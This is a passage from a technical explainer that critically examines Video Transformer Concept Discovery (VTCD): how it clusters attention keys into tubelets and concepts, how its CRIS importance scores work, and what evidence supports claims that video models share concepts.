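# Unsupervised concept discovery in video transformers and the evidence that concepts are shared across models

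## What would it mean for two video models to share a concept?

A video transformer is a neural network that takes in a short video clip and outputs information about it, such as the name of an action or the outline of an object in every frame. To do this, the network computes millions of intermediate numbers whose meanings no programmer chose. Concept discovery methods sort those numbers into pieces that a person can recognise, like "the moving hand" or "the container". Unsupervised methods do this without a predefined list of concepts.

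Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, extended this kind of analysis to video transformers. Their method, Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD), groups a network's internal features into connected regions of space and time, then gathers similar regions from many videos into concepts. They ran it on four networks trained in different ways, found concepts that matched across all four, and concluded that some mechanisms are universal in video transformers. The strength of that conclusion depends on what it means for two networks to share a concept, which can mean several things, some much harder to establish than others.

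### How a video transformer works

VideoMAE (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) is a typical video transformer, and two of the four networks are VideoMAE models. It cuts a clip into blocks, each two frames deep and 16 by 16 pixels across. A linear map turns each block's pixel values into a feature vector, called a token. A clip of 16 frames at 224 by 224 pixels becomes 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 tokens. The network adds a position code to each token so that later stages can use the block's location in the frame and its time in the clip.

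The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the base-sized version, and every layer updates every token. The parts of a layer that move information between tokens are its attention heads, which work in parallel. A head multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

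w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

*d* is the length of a key. Token *i* receives the weighted sum of all the values, Σ_j w_ij v_j. If the keys of the tokens on a ball align well with the query of a token on a hand, the hand's token receives information from the ball's tokens.

VTCD clusters keys by default, a choice Kowal and colleagues made because earlier work on image transformers had found that keys gave the most meaningful clusters. Tokens in a cluster have similar keys, so any given query gives them similar attention weights. The default analysis leaves out the values, which carry the information the head passes on from those tokens.

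### Four models and two datasets

Training, rather than the architecture, determines what the features will hold. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce an error over many examples, and the four models differ in the error they are trained to reduce.

*Tracking through Containers and Occluders in the Wild* (Van Hoorick, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2023) introduced TCOW, a model built to follow objects that go out of sight. TCOW takes a video and a mask of one target object in the first frame, and returns three masks for every frame: the target with its hidden parts, the object in front of it, and any container around it. Its training was supervised, meaning that each example came with the correct output, and its weights started from a network that had learned to classify still photographs. The paper scores masks by intersection over union, which is the area that two masks share divided by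 the area that either covers. TCOW's final masks of the target average 53.0% on test videos like those it trained on, but only 16.6% in frames where another object hides the target completely. TCOW is therefore rather poor at the tracking it was built for, which is a reason for caution when a concept inside it looks like a tracker.

The self-supervised VideoMAE was trained without labels. Tong and colleagues hid 90% of the blocks and scored the network on how closely it filled in the missing pixels. They hid the same positions in every frame because neighbouring frames are nearly alike, and the network could otherwise fill most gaps by copying from the next frame.

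The other VideoMAE classifies actions and was trained first on reconstruction, then on action labels. On the Something-Something-v2 dataset, Tong and colleagues got 32.6% accuracy from labels alone and 69.6% when reconstruction came first. The model card for the public classifier, Hugging Face's *VideoMAE (base-sized model, fine-tuned on Something-Something-v2)*, describes the same two stages. Kowal and colleagues write only that they used public checkpoints, so their two VideoMAEs probably came from the same weights. A concept found in both may come from those shared weights, an explanation that would not apply to unrelated networks.

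InternVideo (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) learned from captions. Contrastive training teaches a network to give a clip a vector close to that of its own caption and far from those of other clips' captions. Wang and colleagues started from CLIP, a network already trained to match images with text, and added a captioning task. They also mixed in 100 million captioned still images, in batches six times as large as the video batches. InternVideo also has a second encoder that learned by reconstruction, much as VideoMAE did, but the comparison in VTCD concerns the contrastive video-text model.

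One of the two sources of videos is *Kubric* (Greff, Belletti and colleagues, 2022), an open-source program that puts three-dimensional objects in a scene, simulates their physics and renders the result. Because the simulator records the position of every object, it can supply exact masks even for objects the camera cannot see. TCOW's version has 4,000 videos of 36 frames. Each video has 6 to 36 objects that start with random velocities and, by chance, collide, fall into containers and hide one another.

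Something-Something-v2 consists of real footage. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) describe the first version in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*. Crowd workers received a template such as "Dropping [something] into [something]", picked objects from around them and filmed themselves acting it out. Goyal and colleagues wanted labels that depend on what happens over time, and they point out that in many older action datasets one frame is often enough to guess the label. Qualcomm, which distributes the second version, lists 220,847 videos under 174 labels.

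One of the labels, "Dropping something behind something", has 991 videos in Qualcomm's list and is one of the two classes on which Kowal and colleagues searched for shared concepts. TCOW cannot run on such a video without a starting mask, so they drew one by hand around the most salient object. Of the four networks compared, TCOW was the one working on footage unlike its training data, and it was also given the location of an object, which the other three were not.

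### Concept discovery before VTCD

The approach began with still images. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which cuts images of one class into segments at three resolutions and runs each segment through the classifier. It then clusters segments with similar internal activations and treats each cluster as a candidate concept. ACE scores each concept by the share of the class's images whose class score rises when their activations are shifted towards that concept. People found the clusters coherent. When asked to pick the odd one out of six image segments, they were right 99% of the time.

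*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) replaced the segments with rectangular crops and the clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation, which expresses each crop's activations as a weighted sum of a few shared patterns, with no negative weights. Each pattern serves as a concept.

Concept-based explanation had already been applied to video before VTCD, although Kowal and colleagues describe earlier work as confined to images. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2022) extended ACE to video in *Spatial-temporal Concept based Explanation of 3D ConvNets*, and Ji, Wang and Kato (2023) developed the method further in a longer paper of the same title. They worked with 3D convolutional networks, an older design that slides small learned filters over space and time. They cut the video itself into regions of similar pixels and clustered those regions one action class at a time. VTCD was new in studying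 transformers, forming regions from the network's own features, and comparing several video models with one another.

Video makes all this harder. There are many more possible regions, and a concept can now be an event, or a region that moves and changes shape. The network can also keep features about an object that is hidden from view, perhaps at tokens that show only what is in front of it. And because most things move little between frames, a method that only groups similar-looking neighbouring tokens will often produce a region that follows an object through time, even if the network does no tracking.

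### Four claims of rising strength

Take a clip in which a hand holds a ball above a box and lets go. The ball falls behind the box and stays there, out of sight. Someone who finds that two models "share a concept" of the ball could be making any of these claims:

| Claim | In the example | Evidence that would bear on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same regions | Both models group together the tokens along the ball's path | Overlap between the two models' masks |
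| Same information | In both, the features at those tokens give the ball's position and whether it is behind the box | Reading the same facts out of both sets of features, on new videos |
| Same dependence | Both outputs change when someone alters that information and leaves the rest alone | Interventions on the features |
| Same computation | Both arrive at the hidden ball's position by the same steps | Interventions on the intermediate steps, with matching effects |

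The term "shared mechanism" belongs to the last row: the same computation, with the same causal role, in more than one model.

Two models that pick out the same region may not represent the same information about it. A mask only marks which tokens are included. One model might group the ball's tokens because they are red and round, another because they lie left of centre and move downwards, and the two masks could be identical. Fel and colleagues make a related complaint about heatmaps, which show *where* in an image a decision came from but not *what* the network found there. Kowal and colleagues define their cross-model matches as concepts that "represent the same information", but they score those matches by how much the masks overlap.

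An experiment on TCOW measured one case of the gap. Van Hoorick and colleagues trained a second copy of the model on visible pixels only. On scripted scenes of objects falling into containers, the two copies marked the container almost equally well, with overlaps of 76.8% and 73.9%. For the fully hidden target, the overlaps were 16.0% and 0.1%. The copies therefore look nearly identical if compared only on how well they outline the container, even though only one gives any position for the target. These figures measure outputs, not internal features, so the second copy may still represent the target's position internally, and overlap on the container can't show whether it does.

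A network can also encode information that it doesn't use. The colour of the box may be easy to read from its tokens but make no difference to the answer "behind". Even the ball might not matter, since the opening hand followed by an empty space next to the box could be enough for the label. Ghorbani and colleagues found that an image classifier's most important concept for basketball pictures was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Of the 50 training pictures they looked through, 48 had a jersey. Fel and colleagues warn that concepts that make sense to people are not necessarily the ones a model uses.

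Early video results suggest that the connection can be loose. Ji and colleagues started from a blank video, pasted in regions concept by concept, and measured how much accuracy returned. For one of their networks, accuracy reached 61.9% with the five top-ranked concepts, 56.7% with five random ones and 55.8% with the five lowest-ranked, compared with 85.6% on whole videos. Either the lowest-ranked concepts carried nearly as much of what the network used as the top-ranked ones, or the ranking was poor, and the figures don't show which.

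Two models may also depend on the same object but use different information about it. Erasing the ball's tokens may worsen both outputs, in one model because the colour is lost and in the other because the motion is. This is why the table refers to altering the information and leaving the rest alone, which is harder than deleting a region. The four models also have different outputs. TCOW produces masks, the classifier predicts an action label, the self-supervised VideoMAE reconstructs pixels, and InternVideo measures how closely a video matches a caption. The ball could matter to all four outputs but play a different role in each model.

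Two models can depend on the same information but compute different things from it. Van Hoorick and colleagues compared TCOW with two simple rules, both of which had access to the true masks whenever the target was in view. One rule freezes a hidden object at its last visible position. The other measures the object's speed just before it disappears and moves it on in a straight line. Both rules depend on the last known position, but only the second uses velocity. Even so, they scored nearly the same over all frames of the random Kubric scenes, at 58.3% and 59.8%. In the frames where the target was fully hidden, the straight-line rule scored 15.6% and TCOW 16.6%, but these similar scores don't show that TCOW also extrapolates in a straight line.

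"The same steps" needs a level of description as well. Any two successful trackers take the same steps if the description is as coarse as "find the ball, then follow it", and no two networks with different weights do if the description is fine enough. A testable claim falls between these levels and specifies an intermediate quantity, such as the ball's velocity at the moment it disappears, and the effect of changing it. If a researcher edits that velocity inside each model just as the ball drops out of view, the predicted position behind the box should shift with the edit in a model that extends the ball's path. The prediction should not change in a model that keeps the ball's last position or ties the ball to the box.

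## How does VTCD find concepts without labels?

Claims that two models share a concept depend on the concepts' support masks, and therefore on how VTCD draws them. Kowal and colleagues passed 30 randomly chosen videos through a model and recorded the keys in every attention head. Within each head, the SLIC algorithm divides each video's tokens into connected regions of space and time, called tubelets. VTCD averages the keys in each tubelet into one vector, then uses matrix factorisation to sort the vectors from all 30 videos into concepts. These steps use no labels, though they require several numbers to be set by hand.

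VTCD analyzes each head separately because heads in the same layer often pick up unrelated things. In layer 5 of TCOW, for example, Kowal and colleagues found one head with a concept that covered falling objects and another with a concept that covered a fixed part of the frame. A base-sized VideoMAE has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so VTCD produces 144 separate sets of concepts for it. If several heads jointly represent something, VTCD can only find the separate parts.

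### Why it clusters features instead of pixels

Earlier methods divided the input into segments of similar colour or rectangular crops. Kowal and colleagues avoid this for video because a video has far more possible regions than an image, and because regions drawn by colour may not match anything the network encodes. If a white ball rolls in front of a white box, a colour-based method may put both in one region even when the network's keys distinguish them, and if the ball is behind the box, no region of pixels can show it.

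Clustering features also takes much less computation than clustering pixels, because a VideoMAE clip has 802,816 pixels but only 1,568 tokens. However, the tubelets have coarser outlines, which can only follow the edges of 16-pixel blocks.

Some evidence from image networks suggests that regions drawn from features suit the network better. *Visual Concept Connectome* (Kowal, 2024) reports that its segment sizes followed each layer's receptive field, the area of the input that one feature can depend on, more closely than ACE's did. This comparison doesn't carry over to a VideoMAE, because a token can draw on the whole clip from the first layer. For video, the evidence is that removing VTCD's concepts in order of importance reduced the models' performance faster than removing concepts built from random crops.

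### How SLIC draws tubelets

Achanta, Shaji and colleagues designed SLIC to divide photographs into small patches of similar colour (*SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, 2011). It is a variant of k-means, the standard algorithm that alternates between assigning each point to its nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. In SLIC, each centre has a colour and a position, and only nearby pixels can be assigned to it. VTCD replaces the colour with the key and adds time to the position.

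The distance between a token and a centre is

D = √( d_f² + m² (d_s / S)² )

Here d_f is the distance between the token's key and the centre's key, and d_s is the distance between their positions in space and time. S is the spacing between the starting centres, which SLIC lays out on a regular grid. The compactness, m, sets the distance between keys that counts as much as one grid spacing between positions. When m is small, tubelets group tokens mainly by their keys and can take irregular shapes, while a large m makes them blocky.

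Achanta and colleagues found that 10 rounds of assigning and averaging were enough for most images. These rounds can leave a cluster in several pieces, so SLIC ends by reassigning stray fragments to a neighbouring cluster. Kowal and colleagues wanted connected tubelets because people find them easier to interpret, with only one region of the video to watch. This isn't evidence that the network's own groupings are connected.

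The researchers requested 12 segments per video, set the compactness separately for each model, and kept the other defaults of scikit-image, an open-source image-processing library. The number of tubelets per head can exceed the 360 that 12 in each of 30 videos would give. When 12 segments are requested on VideoMAE's 8 × 14 × 14 grid, the library's grid routine spaces their centres five tokens apart. This fits two centres along the time axis and three along each side of the frame, for a total of 18 per video and 540 over 30 videos. The clean-up can raise or lower the final number of tubelets.

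The default clean-up also limits the size of a tubelet. With 18 centres, the average cluster has 87 tokens. The library merges fragments smaller than half the average into a neighbour and cuts off connected regions at three times the average, so a tubelet normally has between about 43 and 261 tokens. An object that is visible throughout the clip must therefore cover at least five tokens at each time step, an area of roughly 37 by 37 pixels, to get its own tubelet. A large, uniform background is split into several tubelets even if all its keys are identical.

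### A worked example

In a very small example clip, a hand reaches in from the left across a table. The clip has two time steps, and each frame is one token high and four tokens wide. Each token's key has two numbers, (2, −2) for tokens on the hand and (−1, 2) for tokens on the table.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time 1 | hand (2, −2) | hand (2, −2) | table (−1, 2) | table (−1, 2) |
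| Time 2 | hand (2, −2) | hand (2, −2) | hand (2, −2) | table (−1, 2) |

With eight tokens and two clusters, the grid spacing is S = √(8/2) = 2. Suppose the centres start at positions 2 and 4 of the second time step, one on the hand and one on the table. The fingertip token, at position 3 of the same time step, is one step from each centre. Its key matches the hand's, so it joins the hand in the first round. All the other tokens also join the centre with the matching key.

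The centres then move to the averages of their tokens. The hand's centre moves to time 1.6 and position 1.8, and the table's to time 1.33 and position 3.67. Now the fingertip is nearer to the table's centre: the squared distances in position are 1.6 to the hand and 0.89 to the table. Dividing by S² gives 0.40 and 0.22. The key difference between hand and table is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the outcome depends on m:

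| Compactness | Distance to the hand's centre | Distance to the table's centre | The fingertip joins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| m = 1 | √(0 + 1 × 0.40) = 0.63 | √(25 + 1 × 0.22) = 5.02 | the hand |
| m = 20 | √(0 + 400 × 0.40) = 12.65 | √(25 + 400 × 0.22) = 10.67 | the table |

With m = 1 nothing changes after this, and the clip ends up with a tubelet of five tokens that follows the hand and another of three tokens on the table. With m = 20 the algorithm settles on two blocks of four tokens, the left half and the right half of the clip. The keys are the same in both cases. (The switch happens at an m of about 12.)

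SLIC grouped the hand's tokens into one tubelet at m = 1 only because they have similar keys and touch each other. The tubelet looks like a track, since it grows to the right as the hand does, but SLIC doesn't represent objects that persist from one time step to the next.

### From tubelets to concepts

VTCD next reduces each tubelet to a single vector, the average key of its tokens:

t = (1 / n) Σ z_i

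The sum runs over the n tokens of the tubelet, and z_i is the key of token i. Kowal and colleagues describe this as "global average pooling" of the features after setting everything outside the tubelet to zero. Taken literally, that would mean dividing by all 1,568 tokens, which would give small tubelets short vectors and make size affect the clustering. It seems more likely that they meant dividing by n.

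The average discards the order of events. A tubelet whose keys change from "held" to "falling" gets the same vector as one whose keys change from "falling" to "held". VTCD can therefore distinguish them only if individual keys already encode the direction of the change.

The last step sorts the tubelet vectors into concepts. CRAFT used non-negative matrix factorisation for this, but VTCD needs a factorisation that accepts negative data. The non-negative method allows no negative numbers in the shared patterns or their weights, so no sum of patterns can produce the −2 in the hand's key. Kowal and colleagues attribute the negative values to GELU, the activation function in most transformers, which can output small negative numbers where the older ReLU outputs zero. GELU isn't needed to explain negative values in keys, because a key comes from multiplying a token by a learned matrix, and the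 result can have either sign whatever the activation function.

Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, provide one. Their convex version allows the data to have any sign, and it requires every shared pattern to be a weighted average of actual data points. A pattern is then something like the centre of a cluster. Stack the M tubelet vectors as the rows of a matrix T, with d columns for the d numbers in a key. For Q concepts, the method looks for two matrices without negative entries, U and V, that minimise

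‖ T − U V T ‖²

V has Q rows and M columns. Row q contains the weights that average the tubelets into the centre of concept q, so the rows of the product VT are the Q centres. U has M rows and Q columns, and each entry gives how strongly a tubelet belongs to a concept.

Now add a second video to the example. Suppose it also shows a hand and a table, and its tubelets have the average keys (4, −4) and (−3, 6), which point the same way as in the first video but are longer. The four tubelets fall into two concepts:

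| Tubelet | Average key | Belongs to "hand", centre (3, −3) | Belongs to "table", centre (−2, 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video 1, hand | (2, −2) | 2/3 | 0 |
| Video 1, table | (−1, 2) | 0 | 1/2 |
| Video 2, hand | (4, −4) | 4/3 | 0 |
| Video 2, table | (−3, 6) | 0 | 3/2 |

Each centre is the plain average of two tubelets, and multiplying a centre by the entry in the table gives back the tubelet's key exactly. The "hand" concept is a cluster with one tubelet from each video, and its support mask in the first video covers the five tokens of the hand. VTCD outputs only numbered clusters, and a person chooses the names "hand" and "table" by looking at the masks.

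Real data don't fit exactly, and a tubelet can belong partly to several concepts. Ding and colleagues show this on seven points with five numbers each, which k-means splits into a group of three and a group of four. The convex factorisation found the same two groups, but it also gave each point a degree of membership in both. One of the first three points had a degree of 0.31 in its own group and 0.06 in the other. The centres were 0.08 away from those of k-means, compared with 0.53 for a version that puts no constraint on the patterns. The convex fit was slightly worse than that version's, with an error of 0.309 instead of 0.279. VTCD also gives up some accuracy to get centres that resemble actual tubelets.

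To turn degrees of membership into a yes-or-no mask, VTCD needs a rule for which tubelets belong to a concept. Kowal and colleagues don't state one. The simplest rule would assign each tubelet to the concept where its degree is highest.

The algorithm starts from a k-means clustering and adds 0.2 to every membership. Then, in each of about 100 rounds, it multiplies every entry of the two matrices by a correction factor. Without the added 0.2, memberships that start at zero would stay at zero. Ding and colleagues prove that updating the weights never increases the error and that the updates converge. But they may not converge to the best solution, so a different starting point can yield different concepts from the same tubelets. Kowal and colleagues don't report how much their concepts vary with the starting point.

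### A mismatch in the published formula

The formula above isn't the one in the VTCD paper. Kowal and colleagues also define T with one tubelet per row, but they minimise ‖T − TGC‖², where G has d rows and Q columns. The matrices can be multiplied, but the result is a different method:

| | Following Ding and colleagues | As printed in the VTCD paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the weights average | Tubelets | Entries of the key |
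| Size of the weight matrix | Q × M | d × Q |
| Centres of the concepts | May have negative entries, like the keys | No negative entries |
| Membership of a tubelet | Never negative | May be negative |

In the example, where d and Q are both 2, setting both G and C to the identity matrix gives a perfect but useless solution to the printed formula. The two "concepts" are then just the first and second numbers of a key, and the hand's tubelet in the first video belongs to them to the degrees 2 and −2. The printed constraint on the weights has a related problem, because it makes the weights of each key entry sum to one across the concepts, whereas a weighted average needs the weights within each concept to sum to one.

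This is most likely a notation error. Ding and colleagues put data points in columns, so the expression TGC averages data points, as intended. Kowal and colleagues probably kept the expression but switched to rows. The notation was already in use in software: Thurau's *PyMF Convex Matrix Factorization* (2010) has the same form of objective and the same constraint on the sums. In the documentation of another implementation, the Kempner Institute's *Convex Non-Negative Matrix Factorization (Convex NMF)*, data points are in rows, as in VTCD, and the weight matrix has one row per concept and one column per data point. The project page by Kowal, Dave and colleagues, *VTCD* (2024), describes the step as clustering the tubelets and taking the centres as concepts, which also fits the version with Q × M weights but not the printed one. Anyone reimplementing VTCD from the paper should transpose T first.

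### How many concepts per head

The factorisation needs Q in advance. Kowal and colleagues chose it with the "elbow method", using the silhouette score and a threshold of 0.9. An elbow method increases the number of clusters until adding another one brings little improvement. The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. For one tubelet it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other tubelets in its own cluster and b is the average distance to the tubelets in the nearest other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1, and the score of a whole clustering is the average over all tubelets.

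The paper does not make clear how the 0.9 is used, and refers to earlier work on image transformers for the procedure. It is probably a ratio between the scores for successive values of Q, because a minimum score of 0.9 would be very hard to reach. In the example of the two hands and two tables, the average silhouette is only 0.55 even though the factorisation is exact. This is because the factorisation groups keys by direction, even if one is twice as long as another, while the silhouette counts the difference in length as distance.

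A low value of Q, the number of concepts, may group hands with the objects they hold, while a high value may split "hand" into left and right hands, or into hands in different parts of the frame. Either can be reasonable, but two models analyzed with different values of Q may look more different than they are.

### Limits built into the settings

Kowal and colleagues list the need to set the compactness by hand as a limitation. They tuned it for each model on held-out data, choosing 0.01 for TCOW, 0.1 for both VideoMAEs and 0.15 for InternVideo. They don't say how they judged which values were best. If they picked the values that gave the best-looking tubelets, human judgment influenced a method that is otherwise unsupervised.

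The values of m are hard to compare across models. Since m enters the squared distance as m², position has 225 times as much weight for InternVideo as for TCOW if their keys are on the same scale. Achanta and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 40, but their recommendation is for colours, whose range is known. Later versions of scikit-image rescale the input to between 0 and 1 before clustering. If Kowal and colleagues used such a version, an m of 0.1 is small, because a difference of 0.0125 in each of the 64 numbers of a VideoMAE key would count as much as a shift of five tokens. The keys would then determine most assignments. Where keys barely differ, position would determine them instead, and the tubelets of any two models would tend towards the same grid of blocks. This could raise the overlap between the models even without shared concepts.

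Tubelets could be compact even with m at zero, because every token carries a position code and keys in early layers may differ mainly by position. Kowal and colleagues report that heads in TCOW's early layers group tokens by where and when they occur. A block-shaped tubelet in an early layer might reflect what the keys encode, the distance formula, or both, and we can't tell which from the mask alone.

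The paper's second stated limitation is that VTCD struggles with concepts that are spread out in space. The factorisation can partly fix this by putting several tubelets from one video into the same concept. For example, the most important concept found in TCOW covers the target and other objects that look like it. But each piece has to be large enough to survive the clean-up, so small scattered things, such as spilled beans, will mostly be absorbed into the tubelets around them. A relation between objects, like the gap between the ball and the box, may have no region of its own.

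VTCD also restricts each token to one tubelet. If a token on the box encodes both the box and the ball hidden behind it, VTCD can't assign that token to two concepts. A sparse autoencoder can, because it represents a token's features using a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

A sample of 30 videos is enough to find things that appear in most clips, like hands in Something-Something-v2, but it can miss rare events. An event that happens in one video out of 50 has a 55% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 30. If it appears only once, there is nothing in another video to group it with. So if VTCD finds no concept for an event in some model, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. Kowal and colleagues also don't report how much the concepts change with a different 30 videos.

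Finally, VTCD's main results come from clustering keys, though Kowal and colleagues put results for queries and values on the project page. SLIC compares keys by ordinary distance, which counts every difference, whereas the attention head uses a key only by multiplying it with queries. If two keys differ only in a direction that no query picks up, the head treats them as identical, but SLIC may still put them in separate tubelets. SLIC may also miss a small difference that strongly affects attention because the queries are large in that direction. The boundaries of a tubelet therefore don't necessarily mark the differences that matter to the model.

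## How is a concept's importance measured, and is it causal?

A concept here is a group of similar keys, and it may have no effect on the model's output. Kowal and colleagues measure a concept's importance by deleting concepts and recording how far performance falls. Because this intervenes on the network, it can justify causal claims that the support masks can't. But a transformer can lose almost any one concept with little drop in performance, so VTCD deletes many at once, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

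### Why masking one concept at a time fails

The simplest test masks one concept and runs the rest of the network as usual. For a concept c in layer l,

ŷ = f_(l→L)( Z_l ⊙ (1 − B_c) )

Z_l holds the features at layer l, and B_c is the concept's support mask, with a 1 at every token the concept covers and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying Z_l by 1 − B_c sets the features of the covered tokens to zero, and the remaining layers then compute the output ŷ. Earlier researchers ranked concepts in convolutional networks this way, but Kowal and colleagues found that this masking has little effect on performance in video transformers.

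Redundancy is one likely reason. If two heads both carry the ball's position, deleting it from only one changes nothing. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) reports a related test on ViViT, a video transformer trained to classify actions. In a clip of a bowling strike, zeroing the 313 tokens that contributed most to the "bowling" score, a tenth of all tokens, lowered that score only from 17.00 to 16.66, while the runner-up class scored about 9. In a clip of a gutter ball, the score fell from 16.52 to 16.50. These are only two clips, but the deletion covered a larger share of the tokens than an average VTCD tubelet does.

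The amount of redundancy differs between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports tests of vision-language models on images that conflict with what the models have learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, switching off a group of 21 heads changed some of the answers, and in 85.5% of those examples, switching off any single head in the group did not change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Masking one unit at a time would therefore understate importance much more in Qwen-VL 7B than in PaliGemma 3B.

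Later parts of a network can also offset a deletion. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) switched off an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model and found that a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that in such cases the later components keep responding to their input as before, and nothing new switches on. Suppose one component adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a later component that reads its signal subtracts 2. Deleting the earlier component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. In four language models, they found that 68 of 81 later components responded roughly in proportion to the signal from upstream, and 52 of these counteracted it. Neither group studied video models, so it is unknown how much of the weak effect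 in video comes from this offsetting.

Deletion tests can also fail for concepts in image transformers. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) reports a score of 0.98 for inserting its concepts and 0.02 for deleting them. It calls for a deletion test suited to the class token, an extra token that many classifiers use to make their prediction.

### Masking random sets of concepts

Concept Randomized Importance Sampling (CRIS) gets around redundancy by masking many concepts together. It draws a random set of concepts from all layers and heads, masks the whole set, and records how far performance falls. After K such sets, the score of concept c_i is

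s_i = (1/K) Σ_k [ D(ỹ, y) − D(ŷ_k, y) ] · 1[c_i ∈ C_k]

D measures performance against the correct answer y, ỹ is the output of the intact model, and ŷ_k is the output with set C_k masked. The last term is 1 if the set includes the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The score adds up the drops from every set that included the concept and divides by the total number of sets. Kowal and colleagues used 4,000 sets for most models and 8,000 for TCOW, whose scores took longer to stabilize.

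The idea comes from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which explained image classifiers by covering random parts of a picture and scoring each pixel by the classifier's average confidence when that pixel was visible.

A model with three concepts is enough to show why this works. A and B carry the same information, C is irrelevant, and the output fails only when the mask covers both A and B. Performance is 1 when the output is right and 0 when it fails. There are eight possible sets:

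| Masked set | Drop in performance | Added to A | Added to B | Added to C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum divided by 8 | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Masking the concepts one at a time gives all three a score of zero. CRIS correctly ranks A and B above C. But it gives C a score of 0.125, even though C never makes any difference, because it attributes part of the effect of masking A and B to C when all three are in the same set.

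The scores are therefore not effect sizes. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that explain a model by deleting inputs, makes a related point about *RISE*, which scores an input by averaging the model's output over the sets that include it and ignores the sets that don't. The Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power, subtracts the average over the sets without the input. It therefore satisfies the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for an input that never changes the model's output.

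| Score | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop when masked alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CRIS | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Average drop over the sets that mask the concept | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the sets include each concept independently with the same probability p, there is a simple relation between CRIS and this difference:

s_i = p·d̄ + p(1 − p)·b_i

Here d̄ is the average drop over all sets, and b_i is the average drop with the concept masked minus the average drop with it left in. At p = 0.5, b_i is the Banzhaf value. Every concept's score includes the same p·d̄ term, even if the concept has no effect. So with enough sets the ranking is reliable, but a positive score is not evidence that a concept matters.

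Kowal and colleagues write that they mask "a high percentage" of the concepts but don't give the figure, and the scores depend on it. In the example, A scores p² and C scores p³. At p = 0.1 these are 0.01 and 0.001, so masking almost never shows that A matters. At p = 0.9 they are 0.81 and 0.729, and the irrelevant concept looks nearly as important as the others. The gap is widest at p = 2/3. With n interchangeable concepts instead of two, it is widest at p = n/(n + 1), so with ten it is best to mask 91% of the concepts. Redundancy is a good reason to mask heavily, but heavy masking also raises the scores of all the other concepts.

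Chance adds some error to the scores because some concepts are masked more often than others. With 4,000 sets that each mask about half of the concepts, a given concept is masked in about 2,000 of them, typically give or take 32. CRIS divides by the total number of sets instead of this count, so scores can differ by 1 or 2% for this reason alone. This won't change the rank of a concept that scores far above the rest, but it could reorder many in the middle.

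### Do the rankings predict what happens when concepts are removed?

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by removing more and more concepts, starting with either the most or the least important. If a ranking is good, performance should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. They tested TCOW on Kubric videos and the VideoMAE classifier on ten randomly chosen classes of Something-Something-v2, averaging the results over the classes.

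The paper compares CRIS with a random order, with masking one concept at a time, and with integrated gradients, which adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature as the features grow from zero to their actual values. CRIS did much better than the random order and single masking on both models, VideoMAE and TCOW. It also did much better than integrated gradients on VideoMAE, but the two were about equal on TCOW, so the evidence that masking large sets of concepts works better than using gradients comes from only one model.

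In another comparison, random crops of the video replaced VTCD's tubelets. The numbers below are presumably areas under the removal curves, so lower is better when the most important concepts are removed first, and higher is better when the least important are removed first.

| Regions and ranking | TCOW, most important first | TCOW, least important first | VideoMAE, most important first | VideoMAE, least important first |
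| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random crops, single masking | 0.174 | 0.274 | 0.240 | 0.300 |
| Random crops, CRIS | 0.166 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.607 |
| Tubelets, CRIS | 0.102 | 0.288 | 0.094 | 0.625 |

VTCD has the best result in every column, but the source of the improvement differs. In the last column, almost all of it comes from the CRIS ranking, which raises the result for random crops from 0.300 to 0.607, while tubelets add only 0.018. On TCOW, most of the improvement comes from the tubelets, and CRIS hardly improves on single masking when both use random crops.

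The gain from tubelets may simply reflect how many tokens their concepts cover. The test tracks the share of concepts removed, not the share of tokens, so if the top-ranked tubelet concepts cover more tokens than the top-ranked crops, removing them will do more damage regardless of what they represent. Kowal and colleagues don't report how many tokens are removed at each step.

The test also uses the same operation as the ranking. CRIS masks random sets of concepts and measures the damage, and the removal curves mask concepts in a fixed order and measure it again. Success shows that scores from random sets predict the damage from removing concepts in sequence. That is useful and was not guaranteed, but it doesn't settle whether the damage comes from losing what a person sees in the concept.

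### Which layers matter most

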